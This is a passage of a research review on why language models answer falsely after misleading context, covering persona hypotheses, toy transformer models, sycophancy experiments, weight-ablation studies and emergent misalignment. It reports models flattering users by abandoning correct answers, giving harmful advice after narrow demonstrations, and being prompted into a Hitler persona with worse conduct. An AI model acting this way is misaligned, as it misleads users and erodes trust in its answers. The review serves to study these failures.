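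However, an event is "certain-false" if the article indicates that it didn't happen, which doesn't mean that the article made a false claim. Li, Peng and colleagues, who built the collection (*MAVEN-Fact*, 2024), told annotators to judge each event only from the text and ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. "The army never attacked the city" would therefore contain a certain-false event even if the sentence were accurate, and an article about a cancelled expedition might contain several.

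The documents are also a poor place to look for unreliable authors. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but they come from *MAVEN*, an earlier dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) built from 4,480 Wikipedia pages. The count shows that reports of things that didn't happen cluster in encyclopedia articles, but this is almost no evidence about whether false claims cluster on the web.

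False claims probably tend to appear together, since some websites publish little except conspiracy theories. But if this tendency is weak, keeping track of reliability would do little to help a model predict text. To measure the tendency, researchers would need to fact-check several claims on each of many ordinary web pages, then compare how often two false claims share a page with how often they would by chance.

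### The persona hypothesis

An author's reliability on one subject helps a model predict what they will say on another only if reliability carries over between subjects. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that it does, because truthful authors resemble one another. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, agree on many facts and write in a similar style. According to the paper's persona hypothesis, a model can group such authors into a truthful persona, infer from a prompt whether the writer belongs to it, and answer accordingly. The paper deliberately leaves open whether the shared features are formality, agreement on certain facts or something else.

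If a model infers a persona from the question, its activations should indicate whether its answer will be true before it starts writing. The researchers first tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-trained version of LLaMA. They recorded its activations on the TruthfulQA questions and trained linear probes to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe, at layer 17, had an F1 score of about 65 per cent. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds.) The score was no better than guessing on the instruction before the question, and rose as the model processed more of the question.

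This is better than chance but far from reliable, and it can be explained without a persona. A probe could do as well by detecting that a question is hard or contains a false assumption. Joshi and colleagues checked whether the probe was relying on the question's topic, and found that it beat guessing within five of the six largest categories. They suggest that the signal probably reflects the question's style or false presuppositions.

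### Training on unrelated truths and falsehoods

Joshi and colleagues' second test is more persuasive. They fine-tuned Alpaca, or trained it further on a small set of examples, using 80 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions with either true or false answers. They then tested it on the rest. A model can't learn anything about the climate from being taught that blood type doesn't affect personality, so a general change in truthfulness would have to come from something other than new facts.

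As a control, they trained other copies on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. Few of these questions have a popular wrong answer, so training on them should improve a model's skill at answering without suggesting a truthful persona. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The last column is for 83 questions about misconceptions, taken from a different source.

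| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, graded by a model | TruthfulQA, graded by people | Other misconceptions, graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on true answers raised the score from 39 to 74 per cent, and training on false ones lowered it to 10. Neither control improved it, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. The score also improved when the researchers left a whole category, such as misconceptions, out of the training data and tested the model on that category. A fifth of the data worked as well as four fifths, which suggests that the training brought out something the model already had.

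But it may have brought out a habit that suits TruthfulQA's questions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the questions may contain superficial patterns. Many rest on a false assumption, and the correct answer is often "no", so a model could learn from the training questions to contradict whatever a question assumes and score much better without any general idea of truth. The controls can't rule this out because ordinary trivia questions don't have the same pattern. Joshi and colleagues also don't report how many of the truthful answers were non-answers.

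The results on the other misconceptions give this objection some support. True answers raised that score by only five percentage points, and the margin of error on each figure was more than ten. False answers lowered it by 23 points, which is less likely to be chance. So the evidence that the effect of training spreads to new questions is stronger for falsehoods than for truths. But a model that had learned to agree with false assumptions would also do worse on both sets, so even this drop isn't clear proof of an untruthful persona.

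### Reliable and unreliable calculators

Researchers can't control which authors resemble one another in real text, so Joshi and colleagues invented artificial authors. These authors write equations using made-up operators, each with a "true" and a "false" meaning. For one operator, the true meaning might be addition and the false one subtraction, so 3 and 2 give either 5 or 1. A reliable author uses the true meaning of every operator at least 80 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one at most 20 per cent. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on these equations, each starting with a token that identified its author.

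They compared two versions of this world. In the first, three authors wrote equations with all four operators. Two were reliable on every operator and the third on none, so the reliable pair formed a truthful persona. In the second, each author was reliable on only two operators, and these pairs of operators overlapped little from author to author. The model saw plenty of true equations in both versions, but they came from recognisable groups of authors only in the first.

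Additional authors used only three of the four operators in training, and the model then had to predict their answers on the fourth. With a truthful persona in the data, it predicted true answers for an author who had been reliable on the other three operators and false answers for one who had been unreliable. Without a persona, it predicted false answers for the most reliable of these additional authors, because it followed the closest match among the original authors, who was reliable on two of the same operators but wrong on the fourth.

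The experiment therefore shows that how the model generalises depends on how truth is distributed among authors, not just on how much truth there is. It also gives some evidence on whether a model still represents the correct answer when it gives a false one. Linear probes could read the true answer from the last layer at least 92 per cent of the time, even for unreliable authors, and the false answer at least 79 per cent of the time. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right less than 50 per cent of the time. The small model seems to have worked out both answers and then chosen between them according to the author.

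However, "true" is only a label in this experiment. The researchers picked one meaning of each operator at random and called it true, and the model would have behaved the same way if they had swapped the names. The model learned that authors fall into two groups. In real text, one group's statements also match reality, which may make them more consistent and easier to predict, but the experiment made both meanings about equally difficult. The experiment also used a token to identify the author, while a real model has to infer the author from the text itself.

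### A world of four tokens

Ravfogel and colleagues used a toy world with no authors. Every training example has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are their attributes. An example might stand for "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. No token indicates which kind of example it is, so the only way to tell is to compare $y$ with what the model has learned about $x$.

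The benefit of finding out is easy to calculate. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Suppose there are $K$ possible attributes, where $K$ is large. A model that knows which kind of example it is reading has no loss on the final token of a true one and a loss of $\log K$ on a false one, where it can only guess. A model that doesn't know has to hedge. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spreads the rest over all the others, which adds $-\log \rho$ to its loss on true examples and $-\log(1-\rho)$ on false ones. The average saving from knowing is therefore

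$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is the binary entropy of $\rho$, which measures how uncertain a reader is about the kind of example before reading it. It peaks at one bit when half of the examples are true and falls to 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are true. So in mostly accurate text, a model gains little on average from tracking truth, although it gains a lot on the rare false passages.

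Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a transformer with a single layer could do this. When the model reads $x$, it retrieves the correct attribute $g(x)$ from memory, and when it reads $y$, it retrieves the subject that $y$ really belongs to. Together, the two tokens add this to the residual stream:

$$\big(\alpha_2\, e_{s(y)} - \alpha_1\, e_x\big) + \big(\beta_1\, u_{g(x)} - \beta_2\, u_y\big)$$

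Here $e$ and $u$ are the directions that represent a token as an input and as an output, $s(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to, and the four coefficients are positive. If the statement is true, then $s(y)$ is $x$ and $y$ is $g(x)$, so the two terms in each bracket point in opposite directions. The squared length of the sum is therefore smaller by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$ than it is for a false statement.

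Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard length, then turns this difference into a difference in confidence. After a true statement the total is short, so rescaling enlarges what remains, including the prediction for the second subject. After a false statement the total is long, so rescaling shrinks that prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in this model a linear classifier can separate true from false statements at $y$ only with the normalisation step.

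When they trained all the weights of a one-layer model, using 512 subjects and 99 per cent true examples, the model learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of examples and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even after a false statement. A linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false statement. This made its predictions fit the training data better, because the attribute that followed a false statement there was nearly always wrong too.

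The order makes sense, because a model can't detect that a statement conflicts with the facts until it has learned the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers trained on English sentences when they paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones.

Here the model judges a text by checking its claims, whereas under the persona hypothesis it may also judge by style. A model that checks claims should become less accurate after polished falsehoods but not after a badly spelt list of facts, while one that relies on style might do the opposite. The evidence that style alone makes answers less true is weak, which fits claim-checking somewhat better.

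### False sentences before a real model's answer

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, whose training data wasn't designed to fit the theory. They gave it sentences about which languages people speak, either all true or all false, and had it complete another sentence of the same kind. The correct language was about 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones (a difference of 1.52 in negative log-likelihood, over 128 sets of sentences).

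This result fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. The true sentences may have helped the model, in addition to the false ones hurting it, and separating the two effects would require a comparison with no preceding sentences. All the sentences were also about people's languages, so the model might have learned only that this list pairs people with the wrong languages, not that the author is generally unreliable. False sentences about another subject, such as chemistry, would have been a better test.

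The researchers tested saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to see whether the two phases occur in real training. In these tests, the final statement followed a context that was entirely true or entirely false. The table shows how often the model completed the statement correctly, how much more uncertain its predictions were after a false context (the difference in entropy), and how well a linear probe distinguished the two kinds of context.

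| Training step | Correct completions | Added uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases, since the added uncertainty kept growing after memorisation had slowed. But all three measures rose together from step 3,000, with no abrupt change like the toy model's. They suggest this is because a real model is exposed to new facts throughout training. In Pythia, the separation built up gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that layer normalisation creates it. So the toy model shows one way a transformer could come to track truth, but real models probably do it differently.

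### How fast does the evidence add up?

In the worked example, each false answer counts as much as the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a more flexible version of the same calculation to real models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a certain character would, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. They also used activation steering, adding a vector to the model's activations to push it towards or away from the character.

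Their formula gives the logarithm of the odds that the model will answer in character:

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $m$ is the strength of the steering. The constant $b$ represents the odds before any demonstrations, and $a$ is the effect of steering on those odds. Demonstrations add evidence with weight $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ determines how much that evidence is discounted as it accumulates. The researchers estimated all four constants from the model's behaviour.

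The worked example is the special case with no steering or discounting. There, $b$ is the logarithm of 1/19, or about −2.94, and $\gamma$ is the logarithm of 14, or about 2.64. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 instead of 0, three false answers would raise the chance of an unreliable source to about 84 per cent, not 99. (These values are again only an illustration.)

Because the formula describes log odds, the probability itself follows an S-shaped curve, with little change at first, then a rapid rise and then a plateau. The model is as likely as not to answer in character when the log odds are zero, which happens at

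$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

A small change in the number of demonstrations can therefore change behaviour a lot near $N^*$ but hardly at all elsewhere. This could help explain why studies of misleading prompts find such different effects, if some use too few demonstrations to reach the steep part of the curve.

The formula predicted Llama's average behaviour very well at steering strengths not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98. It did equally well for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which adopted the characters after only a few demonstrations. It also worked for permuted labels in a financial sentiment task (a correlation of 0.96), where the model needed many more demonstrations before it followed the swap. The formula no longer held under very strong steering, which left the answers close to random.

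A good fit doesn't prove that a model is inferring who wrote the prompt. Many processes produce S-shaped curves, and the formula also fits results with permuted labels, where there is no character to infer. Every demonstration pointed the same way, so the experiment didn't test how models weigh true answers against false ones, and the questions were about attitudes, not facts. Bigelow and colleagues have shown that models respond to demonstrations much as a Bayesian would, but applying this to truthfulness is an extrapolation.

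### Does this happen in large-scale training?

In both toy worlds, the researchers built the clustering into the data. Their results show that clustering is enough to make a model track reliability, but not that it is why large models do so. Joshi and colleagues mention another possibility, that models learn from a small number of statements in the training text that carry labels from fact-checking websites.

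The toy worlds also leave out much of what makes real text difficult. A real author may be careful about chemistry but gullible about politics, and a web page may quote a false claim in order to refute it. False statements in the four-token world are random, but real ones are often popular and repeated in the same words. A model could memorise a popular falsehood as fact and then treat the people who repeat it as reliable.

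The gradual improvement in Pythia may not be typical either. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested many checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models. One test measured whether a model had learned what is true or only what sounds true. The demonstrations were claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. Accuracy jumped up and down between checkpoints, even late in training.

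The jumps could be large. One test gave the 32-billion-weight OLMo3 a series of sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the count. Its accuracy was 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, zero after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Pythia's 15 checkpoints could easily have missed swings like these. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so general noise doesn't explain the swings.

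In a test closer to the persona hypothesis, Wen and colleagues gave the model about 90 harmless facts about a historical figure, such as the name of Hitler's dog, written as that person's answers to questions. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the large OLMo3 could name Hitler about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20 and 95 per cent from one checkpoint to the next. Source imitation requires a model both to infer who is speaking and to use that to answer new questions. These seem to be separate abilities, since the model could do the first without reliably doing the second.

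*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions corresponding to character traits form in OLMo3's activations within the first 0.22 per cent of training, and that they can still be used to steer the model after post-training. The paper studied only four traits and leaves open which parts of the training data produce these directions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes as a hypothesis the idea that models learn to simulate the personas in their training text, and that post-training then builds an assistant from fragments of many of them. If that is right, an assistant could keep some ability to imitate unreliable authors, which would help explain why post-training reduces the effect of misleading prompts without removing it.

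We still need an experiment that changes a large model's training data and tests whether its response to false context changes too. Wen and colleagues have done something similar for the counting test. They trained the large OLMo3 further on text chosen to encourage either doing the sums or continuing the count, and in each case the model settled into the intended behaviour. For truthfulness, one could train two models on the same true and false passages, grouped by author for the first model and shuffled for the second so that a false passage was as likely to come after a true one as after a false one. If clustering is what teaches models to follow unreliable sources, only the first model should become less accurate after a few false statements about unrelated subjects.

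## Is the model imitating a source, copying, or weighing evidence?

Training on text may teach a model to imitate unreliable sources, but even a model that can do this might answer falsely for other reasons. It might repeat a pattern in the prompt, treat the prompt's claims as evidence, or agree with what the user seems to believe. Several of these could happen at once, and any of them could lower average accuracy. Researchers can look for differences in which questions the model gets wrong, whose claims mislead it most, and whether its answers depend on the audience.

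### What each explanation claims

The best-known version of source imitation is role-play. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. Its opening instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as such a character plausibly would. Later exchanges add to that description or override it, so a user can get the model to play a character its developers never intended.

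On this account, the model doesn't commit to one character. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only gives answers that fit the earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, one false answer about hydrogen could come from someone joking, a careless student or an expert who made a mistake. Two more false answers make the expert unlikely.

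Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, and said it was unclear how well the metaphor suits models after reinforcement learning. They also proposed a way to distinguish kinds of falsehood. A model that makes things up gives widely varying answers when the user regenerates them, while a model with wrong information in its weights keeps giving the same one. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but its answer should change with the context. This test separates falsehoods caused by misleading contexts from those caused by ignorance, but the rival explanations also predict answers that change with the context.

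Copying is the simplest alternative explanation. In its basic form, the model makes words from the prompt more probable, or gives similar inputs the labels they had in the demonstrations. That can't explain why a model names Sydney as Australia's capital after false answers about hydrogen, Saturn and *Hamlet*, but a more sophisticated version can, in which the model infers a rule from the examples and applies it to new questions. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes experiments with "off-by-one addition", in which every sum in the prompt is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The models work out the ordinary sum, then add one, a step they have inferred from the examples.

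A model might likewise retrieve "Canberra" and then apply the rule "give a well-known wrong alternative". This rule doesn't involve an author and would work on any subject, so the spread of false answers to unrelated topics doesn't prove that the model is imitating a source.

A model that weighs evidence revises its answer based on information in the prompt. Users often want this, for instance when a document corrects an outdated fact. It leads to false answers when the information is wrong and either looks trustworthy or gets more weight than it deserves. This explanation is weakest when the false statements are irrelevant to the question, as when a wrong symbol for hydrogen precedes a question about Australia.

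The last explanation, which researchers usually give for sycophancy, is that the model seeks the user's approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) describe the argument that people give higher ratings to replies that affirm their views, so training on those ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

| Explanation | Answers on unrelated topics | Effect of a more credible source | Swapped labels with no meaning | Effect of who sees the answer |
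|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source imitation | False where the apparent author would err | Truer answers | No sign of an unreliable author | Little |
| Copying | Unchanged, unless the model infers a general rule | None | Same effect as false labels | None |
| Weighing evidence | Unchanged | More false answers if the source is wrong | A naming rule, not a claim | None |
| Seeking approval | False where the user seems to want it | Less than that of the user's own opinion | No opinion to agree with | Less agreement if the user can't see it |

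The explanations differ most in what they predict about a source's credibility. If a model weighs evidence, a falsehood should mislead it more when it appears in a textbook than when it appears in a rumour. If the model imitates the author, the textbook's careful style should make the model's other answers more accurate.

### Does it matter who makes the false claim?

Shapira and colleagues tested this with four recent assistants: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and kept those a model answered correctly with no added claim. One correct answer was enough, whereas Simhi and colleagues required six out of six. They then added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had rated highest, so that the error would be plausible.

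The claim stayed the same while its source changed. In some prompts, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" and named the option. In others, the user attributed the claim to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. In others, the model received the claim from a lookup tool it had called.

Every type of source led the models to abandon some correct answers. Credible sources had a much larger effect than the user's opinion, which had a larger effect than an unqualified third party's. The models also adopted a wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 per cent. Copying alone wouldn't produce this increase, because the prompt named the same option each time.

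Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far a model ought to move. Suppose a question has $K$ options, the model favours $a$, and a source with accuracy $p$ names $b$. If the source's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, the odds of $b$ against $a$ become

$$\frac{P(b \mid \text{claim})}{P(a \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(b)}{P(a)} \times \frac{p}{(1-p)/(K-1)}$$

Suppose a question has ten options, and the model starts with 90 per cent on $a$ and 5 per cent on $b$. A source then gives $b$ as the answer. If the source is right 20 per cent of the time, the odds are still 8 to 1 in favour of $a$, and if it is right half the time, they are 2 to 1 in favour of $a$. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, $b$ becomes the better answer, with odds of 4.5 to 1 in its favour.

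A model can reason well and still give up a correct answer, so Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is right. They don't assume that models follow Bayes' rule. We can't say how many of a model's revisions were justified without knowing how sure it was at the start.

The user relayed most of these claims, and someone who mentions a professor's answer may well favour it, so a model might adopt it out of sycophancy. To test this, Shapira and colleagues had the user and another source endorse different wrong options in the same prompt. They also swapped the two options, so that neither was always the user's. When the models changed their answers, they sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. If sycophancy were the main cause, they should have sided more often with the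 user.

### What if the user can't see the answer?

A model might agree with a user's claim only because the user will see the answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in some prompts that the user would see the answer and could reply, and in others that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

A model that ignored these instructions would also show no difference between the two conditions, so Shapira and colleagues checked that the models understood the instructions. They asked the models who would receive the output and gave them a small game with two choices. "Relay" earned points only if the user received the response, while "safe" earned a fixed number either way. In half of the versions, the better choice depended on who received the response. They report that the models understood who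 would see the answer and used that information when it mattered.

A user's false belief shifted the models' factual answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both audience conditions. This is evidence against the idea that the models were strategically flattering the user.

The result is less informative about where the behaviour comes from. Training on human ratings could instil a habit of agreeing that persists even when no one is watching. Telling the models in both conditions that approval didn't count may also have weakened any attempt to win it. The models followed the user more readily than an unqualified third party, although neither offered any support for the claim, which is consistent with a habit of agreeing with the user.

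Nam and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to take a side on 56 controversial claims, then put the opposite view in the context. The models switched sides in 18 per cent of responses when the user held that view, and in 28 per cent when it appeared in an earlier reply falsely attributed to the model. This fits role-play or copying better than approval-seeking. In coding, however, the user's influence was greater. A user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 45 per cent, while the assistant's earlier mistakes lowered it by 36 per cent.

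### Resisting false claims and accepting corrections

If a model handles false claims and good corrections by the same process, making it resist false claims may also make it reject good corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding questions that each model had first answered wrongly, each paired with a claim supporting the right option. These questions made up half of the set. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's answer 27 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent.

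Half of the claims were correct, so these figures don't measure how often the models gave false answers. Still, even if every answer that Opus adopted from a credible source was right, it must have rejected almost half of the correct answers from those sources. Even if Sonnet accepted every correct answer from the credible sources, it must also have accepted at least 96 per cent of their wrong ones. Opus therefore looks much better than Sonnet on a test that contains only false claims, and much worse on one that contains only corrections.

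The two models might differ in how easily their first answers change, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with and without system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user. These prompts didn't mention other sources, but they made the models less likely to follow those sources too. The drop in following the user and the drop in following other sources had a correlation of 0.87 for the four assistants and 0.90 for two small open models, whose activations the researchers also steered.

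To find out whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a network, the researchers removed weights from those open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. They then estimated how much less likely these replies would become if a weight $w$ were zero:

$$S(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right]$$

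Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on a reply, so a large positive $S(w)$ means that removing the weight should make sycophantic replies less likely. The researchers left weights that mattered for neutral questions and ordinary instructions unchanged. From the rest, they set the 1,000 with the highest scores to zero, about one in ten million. They chose these weights without using any claims from outside sources.

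On new questions, the rate of giving in to the user fell from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent for Llama and from 51.3 to 29.4 per cent for Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location hardly changed either rate. Performance on general tests of knowledge, reading and programming changed little, though Qwen lost 3.6 points on one test of academic subjects.

The models also responded less to reliable sources. The table shows how far a source's claim moved the log odds in the direction it supported, before and after the researchers removed the weights. When the source only expressed doubt, the figure is the fall in the log odds of the doubted answer.

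| Model | What the reliable source did | Shift before | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Corrected a wrong answer | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Llama | Contradicted a right answer | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Llama | Doubted a right answer | 4.24 | 3.68 |
| Qwen | Corrected a wrong answer | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Qwen | Contradicted a right answer | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Qwen | Doubted a right answer | 22.61 | 13.43 |

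In Llama, the intervention reduced the response to good corrections by more than half and the response to false ones by 40 per cent, which is a poor trade-off. The trade-off was somewhat better in Qwen, where the response to good corrections fell by 25 per cent and the response to false ones by 36 per cent.

When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 30 per cent of the chosen weights in Qwen and 39 per cent in Llama were the same as before. The overlap was 70 and 85 per cent when they used new examples of sycophancy, and about 1 per cent when they selected weights for plain factual recall. Sycophancy and accepting claims from reliable sources therefore depend on only partly the same weights.

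Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, in which the model gives too much weight to a user's unsupported opinion. The Llama results are also consistent with copying. Removing the weights greatly reduced the effect of claims that named an option, but reduced the effect of mere doubt by only 13 per cent. Some of the removed weights may have made whichever option the prompt named more probable, regardless of who named it. Qwen doesn't show this pattern, since its response to doubt fell by 41 per cent.

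A separate check shows that the weights weren't needed for every kind of in-context learning. The researchers gave the models demonstrations with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings changed from one prompt to the next. After the weights were removed, Llama's accuracy at judging the tone of film reviews went from 90 to 88 per cent, and Qwen's didn't fall. Learning a pattern from demonstrations seems to rely on different weights from revising an answer in response to a claim, though each test had just 100 items.

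The intervention had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or on validation of their moral views. Approval-seeking may still explain why a model praises a bad poem, even if it isn't the main reason the model accepts a wrong date.

### How well do the explanations fit the other evidence?

Results with false demonstrations partly support copying. When the assistant's earlier turns contained a randomly chosen wrong answer, most of the small models' errors repeated that answer, whereas a model imitating an unreliable author would make other mistakes too. Halawi and colleagues also found attention heads that promote the false labels attached to similar inputs. But in the middle layers, their control with the labels "A" and "B" gave different results from the control with real words, so learning a new naming rule doesn't fully explain the findings.

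Experiments that varied the apparent source of a falsehood mostly support the view that models weigh evidence, since the same falsehood usually misled models more when it appeared in a research paper than in a tweet. But these experiments barely test whether models imitate a source.

Lin and colleagues' conspiratorial prompt is a better test of imitation. Given this prompt, GPT-3 blamed aspartame for a list of diseases, although the prompt made no claim about sweeteners. A conspiracy theorist might well give that answer, and neither simple copying nor weighing evidence explains it. Joshi and colleagues found that training models on unrelated true or false answers also changed how truthfully they answered new questions, but a general rule such as "contradict the question's assumption" could have the same effect.

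A model could be imitating a source that is wrong about one subject and right about others. After the conversation about chakras that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, Gemma answered none of the chakra questions correctly but got 95 per cent of general questions right. A believer in chakras would presumably also know that sound can't travel through a vacuum. Weighing evidence would explain those figures too, because the conversation contained claims only about chakras. The argument between two copies of a model is harder to explain that way, because the probe's scores shifted back and forth with the speaker.

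A model might also take false answers as a sign that the user wants to play a game of giving wrong answers. If so, telling it to answer correctly should fix the errors, but in Simhi and colleagues' tests this corrected at most about half of them.

### Spread beyond the examples

Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects, offers a stricter test of how far a context's influence spreads. Researchers first saw this effect after fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code began to praise dictators, but mostly did not when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

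That paper traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before the fine-tuning. Removing them throughout the fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model without that fine-tuning produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4 per cent of answers. This supports a persona account of fine-tuning, though a prompt may work differently because it does not change the weights.

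Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, they attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context. But a context can contain either behaviour to continue or information to consult, so the newer paper tested the two separately. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of bad advice, either as an assistant's earlier answers or as excerpts from documents, then asked it questions on other subjects.

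For advice about money, 28.6 per cent of answers to clearly unrelated questions were harmful after the demonstrations, compared with 1.1 per cent after the documents. For advice about sport, the figures were 31.4 and 1.4 per cent. Demonstrations of false beliefs also caused broad misbehaviour more often than documents containing the same beliefs. The difference was 16.4 percentage points in Gemini and 12.5 in Grok 4.1.

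Source imitation can explain this spread, and so can a rule such as "be reckless". Copying particular answers can't explain it. Weighing evidence can't either, because bad financial advice isn't evidence about how to cope with loneliness, and the documents contained the same advice.

The paper acknowledges that ordinary instruction-following would also produce much of the pattern. In one test, harmful answers to the full set of questions rose from zero to 68 per cent when the prompt told Gemini to continue in the style of the documents. The same instruction with safe documents produced no harmful answers to the unrelated questions.

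GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents. Yet Shapira and colleagues found that slightly newer GPT and Claude models still changed correct answers after a false claim. Weighing evidence may therefore be the more important cause of error in current assistants. However, developers train assistants specifically to avoid harmful advice, so a model might still imitate a misinformed adviser even if it refuses to imitate a reckless one.

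The clearest case of a prompt's effect spreading to unrelated questions comes from a prompt with nothing false or harmful in it. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B facts about Hitler's life, written as answers to questions and without his name. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half of the time. Its average score for good conduct also fell, from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

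The model must have inferred who was speaking, because the context contained no falsehood to copy or believe and no user opinion to agree with. The method also worked with some American presidents and a film character. It failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, which aren't associated with any well-known person. Berczi and colleagues take this to mean that the model needs a coherent character in its training data to switch to. If so, three random errors about chemistry, planets and plays may be a weak cue for imitation, because they don't suggest a particular character.

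When a reader objected that Llama's responses often noted that someone seemed to be assembling a profile, the researchers agreed that the effect is largely role-play. The models infer that the user wants a character and play one. That is still source imitation, but a model that can detect that it is acting might be easier to bring back with a plain request for the truth. The researchers also scored conduct rather than accuracy, so they didn't show that the model gave false answers to factual questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

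### An experiment to separate the mechanisms

No single explanation fits all of these results, and different mechanisms may well produce different errors in the same model. Given a conspiracy article, a model might copy its wording, imitate its author, treat its claims as evidence, or give the answer the user seems to want. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary the wording, the author, the claims and the user's apparent views independently and see which answers change.

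Researchers could start with questions that a model reliably answers correctly, and write eight false claims about health. The prompt would present the claims as either the assistant's own earlier answers or a quoted document. The claims would sound as if they came from either a medical reference work or a rumour-monger, and the user would either endorse or doubt them. These choices combine to give eight prompts, and eight matching prompts with true claims would serve as controls.

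The test should include questions directly about the false claims, questions about what follows from them, and questions on unrelated subjects. Only half of the unrelated questions should have a popular wrong answer.

- If the model copies, it should mainly repeat the false claims themselves, whoever seems to have written them.
- If it weighs evidence, the errors should extend to what follows from the claims, and the medical reference work should do more damage than the rumour-monger.
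- If it imitates the author, the rumour-monger should cause more errors on unrelated questions, especially those with a popular wrong answer, and mostly when the claims appear as the assistant's own answers.
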